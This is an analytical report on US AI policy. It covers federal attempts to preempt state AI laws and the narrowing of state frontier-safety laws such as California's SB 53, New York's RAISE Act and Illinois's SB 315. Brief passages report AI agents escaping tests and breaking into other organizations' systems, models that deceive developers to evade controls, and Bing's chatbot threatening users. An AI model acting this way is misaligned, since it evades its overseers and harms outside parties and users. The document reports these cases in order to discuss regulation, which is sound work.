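The vote shows how little support there was for blocking state laws without replacing them with federal rules. It is much weaker evidence about support for a bill such as the FRONTIER Act, which would provide those rules.

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for a ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House leaders considered adding the ban to the annual defense bill but left it out of the final text. Trump then turned to executive action.

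### Trump's order and the March 2026 framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists three objections to state laws: fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some laws reach beyond state borders. The only example it names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which is a civil rights measure rather than a rule about catastrophic risk.

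Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14365 does not itself invalidate any state law. Trump instead gave federal agencies a series of tasks, most due within 90 days. Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365’s Impact On AI Regulation* (2026) found that almost none were complete when the main deadline passed.

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Began January 9 |
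| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Not published by the deadline |
| Notice barring listed states from some broadband funds | March 11 | Still missing at the end of September |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on preemption | March 11 | Proposed on July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Could not start in March without the list |
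| Proposed legislation | None | White House framework on March 20 |

The proceeding at the Federal Communications Commission could matter most to frontier developers. The commission would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws, and reporting and disclosure are the main duties under the California and New York laws. But Congress created the commission to regulate communications such as radio, television and telephone service, so the commission would first have to show that its authority covers AI companies' safety reports.

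In its March 20 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The December order required this proposal to leave alone otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the proposal, so the Justice Department can still sue over state laws on any of these subjects.

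Broadband Breakfast reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, praised the framework's urgency. The privacy group EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it. Neil Chilson, who runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute and joined a May panel of preemption supporters, also said the power ultimately lies with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

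### The Justice Department's lawsuits

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo listed three grounds for suing: state laws may burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations, or be otherwise unlawful. The second ground is weak against frontier safety laws because there are hardly any federal regulations for them to conflict with.

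A First Amendment argument may be stronger. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that violate the amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the social media company X was likely to win its challenge to part of a California law that made platforms report how they handle categories such as hate speech. A frontier developer could similarly object to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. California could answer that a safety plan, like other businesses' hazard disclosures, describes what a company does with a dangerous product, and that the plan doesn't require an opinion on a political controversy.

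The department has so far joined companies' lawsuits. In April it intervened in xAI's suit against Colorado, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, but the legislature replaced the challenged law before a court ruled. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that the department also supported xAI against Minnesota. The state had banned AI tools that turn a real person's picture into a nude or sexual image, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with one no vote.

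AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI sued on July 27, less than a week before the law took effect, arguing that the law restricted speech. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He said that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue, that it had not shown irreparable harm, and that the public interest weighed "steeply" against its request. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. xAI appealed the same day.

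The ruling was a practical victory for Minnesota, but the court did not rule on preemption, which xAI had not argued. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a ruling on the administration's theories as something to watch for.

In October the new attorney general, Todd Blanche, merged the task force into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Under Trump's order, the old group's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state laws. The new one coordinates cases against foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse AI. It also handles the department's civil lawsuits over AI, so it can keep challenging states. But those challenges now compete with other work for lawyers' time.

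### Withholding broadband money

Trump's order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. BEAD gives states money to extend high-speed internet, and the non-deployment money is what remains after the administration approves every state's construction plan. Congress provided $42.45 billion in 2021, and the administration expected about $21 billion to remain, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). States had hoped to spend much of the remainder on related projects such as worker training and telehealth.

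Congress can attach conditions to money it offers states if the conditions are clear and related to the program's purpose. The administration argues that inconsistent AI rules undermine the broadband program by holding back applications that depend on fast networks. But Congress wrote no AI condition into the 2021 law. An agency that adds one after states have designed their broadband programs would have to find authority for it in the statute.

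No court has tested this because the administration has not yet denied a state money over its AI laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that guidance on the funds was a couple of months away. In June, Arielle Roth, the head of the broadband agency, promised it by the end of summer. A September notice allowed some of the money to be used for more construction but postponed guidance on other uses and the list of ineligible states. The next day, the agency said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

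The delay also affects states the order did not target. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) describes a letter in which six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, asked for the guidance at the end of September. New Hampshire alone had almost $200 million waiting, more than ten times what it had received for construction. A state gains nothing by repealing its AI law to qualify for the money while nobody can spend it.

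The order also tells agencies to consider making other discretionary grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. A state could therefore keep a safety law on the books but agree not to enforce it for several years. Six days after the order, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to stop agencies from spending federal money to carry it out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Democrats could try to add the same language to a spending bill in 2027, but Trump would have to sign it.

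### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement that would apply this power to AI companies that distort their models' answers. The FTC argues that consumers expect accurate answers, so a company that changes its model's answers to satisfy a state's anti-discrimination law without telling users deceives them. On this reading, the state law requires what federal law forbids, so the FTC (2026) concludes that federal law overrides the state law wherever the two conflict.

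The FTC's argument is weakest in its reliance on secrecy. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the targets as companies that steer answers toward undisclosed objectives. If a company tells users that it adjusts its model to comply with Colorado law, it seems able to obey both governments, which removes most of the conflict. EPIC (2026) goes further and argues that following a consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws.

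Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the proposal is also guidance, not a binding rule. Courts owe such a statement little deference on preemption. In 2009 the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's claim, made in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of a drug's label overrode state lawsuits over missing warnings. The FTC could still sue companies under its theory, and that threat might persuade some to resist state requirements.

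The FTC cited Colorado's AI Act as its example of an offending law, although Governor Polis had signed the act's notice-based replacement seven weeks earlier. The comment period on the proposed statement closed on July 31. Even if the commission adopts the statement unchanged, it would hardly affect laws such as SB 53, because a company can publish a safety plan and report an incident without changing its model's output.

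### The case for a single standard

Companies that operate nationally have to learn each state's rules, and much of that cost is the same for a small business as for a large one. Keith reports that Schruers told a December panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. Schruers also expects some services to leave states where compliance becomes too difficult.

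The CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure is mostly a forecast of economic growth, not a measure of companies' compliance spending. It relies on the CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as the CCIA assumes, and the extra revenue fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $320 billion.

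The estimate covers state AI laws as a whole, so it is weak evidence about frontier safety rules. The strongest cost argument, that state laws burden small businesses, also applies poorly to frontier rules because their thresholds exclude nearly every company. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary 15-day deadline.

A better argument for national rules on frontier models is that a catastrophe caused by one would not stop at a state border, and voters in Ohio have no say in a California law that determines how companies manage the risk. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

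### The case for letting states experiment

Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy," a phrase that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. One state can try a rule while the others watch, and a mistake does less damage than it would in a national law. State trials are especially useful for AI because nobody has much experience with safety audits or incident reports.

So far, the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition of an incident, so comparing them cannot show whether a wider definition would work better. A state that required developers to report every escape from a test environment would provide more evidence, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would prevent this by barring new state rules on the subject.

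The best reason not to preempt state AI laws now is that Congress has not passed anything to replace them. All three speakers on the December panel doubted that it would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Preempting state laws before then would leave frontier developers bound only by voluntary promises. Waiting also has a drawback for supporters of a national standard, because states keep adopting different laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light regulation, warned in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

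### How the threat works before any ruling

In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's AI transparency bill and considered it "unfixable." The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast. The White House helped stop it without a court ruling. Fiefia, who won his June primary with 69.5% of the vote, plans to reintroduce the bill.

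National figures are harder to interpret. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed, but ten of the remaining states were still in session. Four states, including Texas, also hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could explain much of the drop.

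Neither fear of losing broadband money nor party loyalty to Trump explains much about which states passed AI laws. States without a new AI law averaged more BEAD funding than states with one, $921 million compared with $742 million, as would be expected if states with more to lose were more cautious. But California, which Brennen expected to pass a law later in the year, accounts for the difference. Counting it among the states with new laws reverses the pattern, to $780 million for states without one and $874 million for states with one. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed AI laws, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

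The subjects of the new laws may be a better sign of federal influence. States shifted toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection, and the December order had told the White House to exempt state laws on the first two from its proposal to Congress. But these subjects are also popular with voters in both parties. Levy adds that lawmakers had already retreated from broader bills after governors vetoed or derailed them.

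Delaying the Commerce Department's list of onerous state AI laws may help the administration. Without the list, a cautious legislature cannot be sure which bills would get its state listed. Publishing it would reassure the states left off and give the others a specific decision to challenge in court.

Companies have to obey state laws until Congress or a court overrides them, so a developer that ignores New York's reporting deadline because it expects that to happen still risks a fine. xAI's experience in Minnesota suggests that a company that wants a court to suspend a law should sue soon after it passes. The cheapest way to comply is often to do the minimum, such as having existing staff write the required reports instead of building a permanent safety team. A company that has invested so little has little reason to defend the law later, which can make the law less likely to last even if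 the federal challenge fails.

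## How state AI safety laws are weakened, delayed or kept

State politicians have so far cut back state AI bills and laws more than the federal government has. In California, New York and Colorado, Democrats dropped duties that other Democrats had written. Texas Republicans did the same to a Republican bill. In all six states in the table, one party held the governor's office and both legislative chambers.

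| State | Party in power | What lawmakers first proposed or passed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democrats | SB 1047 (2024): safety duties, outside audits and a new oversight board | The governor vetoed it, then signed the narrower SB 53 in 2025 |
| New York | Democrats | RAISE Act (June 2025): a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | The governor negotiated a version close to SB 53, effective January 1, 2027 |
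| Illinois | Democrats | SB 315 (2026): duties like SB 53's, plus annual audits | The governor signed it in July 2026, and audits start in 2028 |
| Colorado | Democrats | AI Act (2024): a duty to prevent discrimination by AI | The legislature delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 |
| Texas | Republicans | A draft of December 2024 similar to Colorado's act | The 2025 law mainly bans intentional misuse |
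| Utah | Republicans | A 2026 bill on safety plans and incident reports | It died after the White House objected, and its sponsor plans to bring it back |

### California's veto and the law that followed

SB 1047 was the first major attempt by a state to regulate frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training, assess risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

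Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security." He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

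Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the weakness he had criticized. It covers only models above the 10²⁶ threshold, and many of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The size threshold was therefore probably not Newsom's decisive objection. The larger change was in what the state required of companies above the threshold.

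| Duty or power | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers publish their own plan and must follow it | No change |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped | No change |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Included | Dropped | No change |
| Outside audits | Required | In an earlier version, then dropped | The state sets rules for auditors, but developers need not hire one |
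| Dedicated oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | Dropped; an emergency services office receives reports | A proposed commission, then dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No change |

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier AI. Their June 2025 report called for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more openness about safety practices. Wiener built SB 53 around the report, so Newsom was considering a bill based on advice he had commissioned. The Hill reports that several prominent California Democrats in Congress had raised concerns about SB 1047, while SB 53 got a better reception. Anthropic endorsed it, and its policy head, Jack Clark, praised the bill for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates."

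SB 53 leaves much of the safety standard to the companies. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own safety plan, but it can also rewrite the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lower its standards legally without any change to the statute. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties section mentions only large developers.

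Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, said the law would strengthen California's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents, which requires staff. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the state Justice Department estimated that it would need eight positions and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without new money. The law's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

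### Audits return as an option

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. Legislators removed that requirement, and they also removed audits from bills on companion chatbots and health care AI. By July 2026, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in California, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

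Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed audit requirements on practical grounds. They called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and pointed out that auditors had no common standards or professional discipline. The committee largely accepted this argument, but doing so can postpone audits indefinitely, because few firms will train auditors if no developer has to hire them.

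SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, are meant to build the AI auditing profession first. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations," which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law will have to register.

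Both bills lost provisions as they moved through the legislature. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version of SB 813 let the attorney general choose private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later version created a state commission to set safety standards. The final law includes neither the certification plan nor the commission. It also states that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

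Amendments to AB 1405 delayed its start from 2027 to 2029. They also removed a proposed 12-month ban on auditors taking jobs with clients after an audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The enacted version forbids auditors from taking such jobs only during the audit, though it also bars audits by anyone with a serious conflict of interest.

SB 53 and SB 813 each passed the Senate without opposition when they required little of companies. Senators approved SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The final version passed the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). SB 813 first passed the Senate by 31 to 7, then by 37 to 0 after its commission was removed. These votes fit the finding by Jacobson and colleagues that the choice of policy tool can split the parties.

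Whether the 2026 laws are a retreat depends on what California does next. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework." Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step toward required audits. If California requires audits later, business groups will find it harder to argue that no qualified auditors exist. The auditors would also have a reason to lobby for the requirement. But the state could spend years approving auditors that few companies hire.

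### New York moves toward California, and Illinois goes further

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 by large majorities. It barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it.

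Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. New York governors often secure such agreements, because the threat of a veto lets them renegotiate a bill that has already passed. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines by 90% and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. Much of the new text followed SB 53, but the amendments kept New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

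The amendments also narrowed the definition of an incident. The legislature's version had counted cases where a model acted without a user's request or a developer's controls failed critically, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The amendments replaced it with California's wording, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. Hochul said the law would create a common standard among the leading technology states.

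Illinois's SB 315 builds on California's law. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any departures from it and assess the developer's internal controls. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can see the full report, while the public gets a summary. Because the audits check compliance, a company could pass by following a weak safety plan.

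OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill before Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it. In 2024, Anthropic had called for third-party testing that companies, researchers and government would develop gradually. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory outside testing for four kinds of risk. The two companies' support probably made it easier for Illinois to adopt a duty that California had dropped a year earlier. Illinois also has no major frontier developer, so its governor risked less by upsetting one.

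The audits are still more than a year away. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, they might never begin.

### Colorado replaces its law before a court can rule

Colorado's 2024 act dealt mainly with discrimination and hardly addressed catastrophic risk. It covered AI that helps make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Developers and businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses also had to assess each system's likely effects. A frontier developer had duties under the act only if someone used its model for such decisions.

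Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI act in May 2024 but warned that it might hold back innovation. He asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They first tried to rewrite it in May 2025 and failed. That August, Polis called a special session to deal with a budget shortfall and put the cost of the AI act on the agenda. Negotiators could not agree on how to divide liability between developers and the businesses that use AI, so the legislature only delayed the start date to June 30, 2026.

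xAI sued in April 2026. It argued mainly that the act violated free speech by dictating what AI models may say. The Justice Department joined the case later that month, arguing that the act denied people equal protection because it exempted AI used to increase diversity. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on telling people when AI helps make an important decision about them.

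xAI's lawsuit probably strengthened the act's opponents, but it doesn't explain the timing very well. Colorado's regular session ends in May, so legislators had to change the act by then or let it take effect on June 30, a date they had set eight months before xAI sued. Polis had also wanted changes since he signed the act, when Biden was still president.

### Texas, Utah and the White House

Texas followed a similar path in less time. In December 2024, Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced a bill that, like Colorado's, imposed a duty of reasonable care and required assessments of high-risk AI. Business groups objected, and by March 2025 he had replaced it with a much narrower bill, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June.

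The Texas law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or using AI with intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce child sexual abuse material. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. It does not require frontier developers to write safety plans or report incidents. Lawmakers narrowed the bill before the White House began pressing states to drop their AI laws, so federal pressure cannot explain the cuts.

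The White House had a clearer role in Utah, where Doug Fiefia's bill died after the administration objected. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, so a late objection is hard to overcome even if many members favor a bill. This is still the best evidence that the White House can stop a state safety law, because the bill had no recorded opposition in committee.

Utah's 2024 AI law, which requires some businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, was due to expire in May 2025. The legislature extended it to July 2027 but required disclosure in fewer situations. The extension suggests that a Republican legislature will keep an AI rule if it does not cost businesses much.

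Federal pressure had less visible effect on Democratic governors. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's order against state AI laws, and Pritzker and Newsom signed new laws in 2026. These governors had little to lose by defying Trump, while a Republican legislator in Utah might need his support in a primary. The White House therefore seems most able to block safety laws in Republican states, where such laws would do the most to build bipartisan support for AI safety.

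### How far party explains the results

States have weakened AI bills or laws even when one party controlled the government, which suggests that party conflict is not the main threat to them. California, New York and Colorado did so under full Democratic control, and Texas did so under full Republican control. The early research that Jacobson and colleagues cite points to unemployment and inflation rather than one-party government, though it also found that individual legislators' party and ideology were becoming more important.

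The six cases cannot settle the question. Legislators can weaken a strong bill only if someone has introduced one, and most of these bills came from Democrats. The table omits states that never considered a safety law, and party may explain why many of them never did.

In the Democratic states, the conflict was often between the governor and the legislature. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which his party's legislators had passed, Hochul renegotiated a bill and Polis pressed for changes to another. A governor answers for the whole state's economy, while many legislators represent districts with no AI companies. Lobbyists also need to persuade only one person when they go to the governor. California's legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto by a two-thirds vote, but it has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years. Newsom and Polis both leave office in January 2027, and their successors may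 weigh safety rules against the economy differently.

Industry lobbying seems to explain the details of the amendments better than party does. Business groups opposed mandatory audits in California, and legislators removed them from one bill after another. But the industry was divided. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called SB 53 "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government," while the main technology trade groups had opposed it. Leading developers can more easily accept rules that match what they already do, but trade groups represent many other companies, which may worry that such rules will lead to further regulation.

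Fear of losing AI companies probably influenced Newsom, who mentioned the industry's size near the start of his veto message. A developer that moved to Texas but kept serving Californians would probably still have to comply with SB 53, because the law defines a frontier developer by the model it trains and does not mention where the company is based. But the move could take jobs and tax revenue out of California, and a governor can worry about that without believing that a company will leave.

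Cost was a minor factor in California, where the Justice Department requested $2 million a year and the state budget is more than $300 billion. Colorado's act also required state and local agencies to check their own AI systems, and legislators were considering that expense while they cut other spending. The budget shortfall helps explain why they reopened the act in August 2025, but they could agree only on a delay because of the dispute over liability.

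Party matters more to which compromises a state will consider. Even after the cuts, California and New York require frontier developers to produce safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois will require audits. Texas, also under one-party control, requires none of these.

### How states copy one another

Political scientists call the spread of laws between governments policy diffusion. In a 2008 study of local smoking bans, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden described four ways it happens: a government can learn from another's results, compete with it economically, imitate it, or respond to pressure from a higher level of government.

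New York and Illinois mostly imitated California. Governor Hochul settled her amendments to New York's bill before California's law, SB 53, took effect, and Illinois legislators passed their bill less than five months after it did, so neither state could have learned much about whether the law worked. Copying an existing text saves legislators effort, and companies may accept it more readily because they have already prepared to comply with it.

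Advocacy groups and their opponents also spread ideas between states. Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which includes private verifiers, and supports a similar provision in the federal FRONTIER Act. Ohio has considered a bill on independent verification organizations, and Connecticut has considered a pilot program. TechNet cited both when it argued against SB 813, warning that each state would develop its own version and that developers could face incompatible standards. States that copy a law closely avoid this problem, which can get worse when they borrow only the general idea.

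State laws that impose the same duties are probably harder to challenge one by one. A developer that persuaded California to repeal SB 53 would still have to publish a safety plan under New York and Illinois law, so it would gain little from the effort. Each additional state that adopts the duties also adds less to a company's costs, which weakens the argument that state laws excessively burden interstate commerce. The three states are also in different federal appeals circuits, so an appeals court decision in one circuit would not bind judges in the other two.

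Colorado's law against AI discrimination was vulnerable partly because other states did not pass similar ones. Texas dropped the provisions it had borrowed from Colorado, and in March 2025 Virginia's Republican governor vetoed a similar bill from a Democratic legislature. By 2026 Colorado was the only state with such a broad law, so critics could call it an outlier. The law was also vulnerable because it was more demanding than SB 53 and covered far more businesses.

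California also wrote SB 53 to reduce conflict with federal rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but breaking it would violate California law. Federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could therefore become binding on a developer that chose it. SB 53 also overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

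The similarity of the three state laws does little to protect them from a federal statute. Congress could override all three with one clause, and a Supreme Court ruling against one would threaten the others. Congress could also easily use their shared text as a model for a national law, which could keep the duties but end the states' power to strengthen them.

States that copy another state's text also copy any mistakes in it, and each legislature has to correct them separately. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to parts of SB 53 every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Its review covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators who want the law to cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in will have to raise the issue themselves.

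## Incidents and public attention

Legislators have little reason to correct or strengthen a safety law while nothing seems to be going wrong. In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems. Most American laws on frontier AI were passed before these incidents, so the dates only partly fit the view, often held by supporters of AI rules, that such events get laws passed.

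### Why prevention wins few votes

A safety rule costs companies money immediately, while the people it protects rarely notice the benefit. If nothing goes wrong, critics can say the rule was unnecessary.

Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a rule cuts that to 1%. The chance of a four-year presidential term without a disaster is about 92% without the rule and 96% with it. Voters can therefore learn almost nothing about whether the rule worked from four years without a disaster. Yet if the disaster would cost $100 billion, the rule is worth about $1 billion a year.

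In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US county election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though the study estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that stored years as two digits and might have misread the new date. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided that experts had exaggerated the danger. Those people may have been partly right, since some countries that prepared much less also had few problems.

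Voters give more weight to problems they can feel. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, reports an October survey in which 46% of registered voters put inflation among their top three issues. In the same survey, 13% chose the national debt and government spending, even though the government had just spent more on interest in a year than on defense. Karlyn Bowman, who studies public opinion, said that people feel price increases immediately but don't think about the debt in their daily lives. An AI catastrophe that has not happened is even more remote from their experience.

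### How an event gets onto the agenda

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that three things develop largely separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that experts and advocates have prepared, and political conditions such as the public mood or an election result. Major policy change becomes possible when someone brings all three together during a "policy window," which may close within months. An accident can open a window, but passing a law still requires a workable bill and enough votes.

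In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at roughly the same time. He found that the effect of such an event depends on who is ready to use it. After earthquakes, an organized community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress to prevent future damage. No comparable group did so after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

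The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 shows how an event can break a deadlock. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills, largely because members disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The spill made it much harder to keep blocking the existing proposals. The Oil Pollution Act became law seventeen months later, with no votes against the final text, and it let states keep stricter liability rules.

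Public attention to a problem rarely lasts, a pattern the economist Anthony Downs called the "issue-attention cycle" in a 1972 essay. Experts worry about a problem that most people ignore, until an alarming event makes the public eager to solve it. Enthusiasm then fades as people realize what they would have to give up to solve the problem, and attention moves to another one. Downs thought issues were especially likely to fade if most people did not suffer from them directly. But he observed that the agencies and programs created during the period of enthusiasm usually survive it.

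Gallup's polls on terrorism track this cycle over an unusually long period. Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. A month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, 46% named terrorism, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). In August 2026, fewer than 1% did.

In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration, which still screens airline passengers. The agency has tens of thousands of employees, and a fee on plane tickets helps fund it. Congress also gave investigators new surveillance powers that year, some with expiration dates. It made most of the temporary powers permanent in 2006 but let the last few lapse in 2020. A rule can thus remain in force after public attention declines, especially if it has no sunset clause.

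### Whether to wait for proof

A respectable argument for waiting for an incident is that governments should understand a danger before they regulate it. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science." Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted lawmakers to first establish AI's "marginal risk," the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. A group of 17 researchers took the narrower position that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence, which leaves room for milder ones.

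The case for waiting is that a rule based on a mistaken theory can burden companies without reducing the real danger. Like the farm and transport policies that locked in pollution, such a rule may also be hard to remove later.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that setting too high a standard of evidence for AI policy delays the research that could meet it. AI companies hold much of the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because the documents could be used against them in court. A good safety record also doesn't prove that a technology is safe, since the space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

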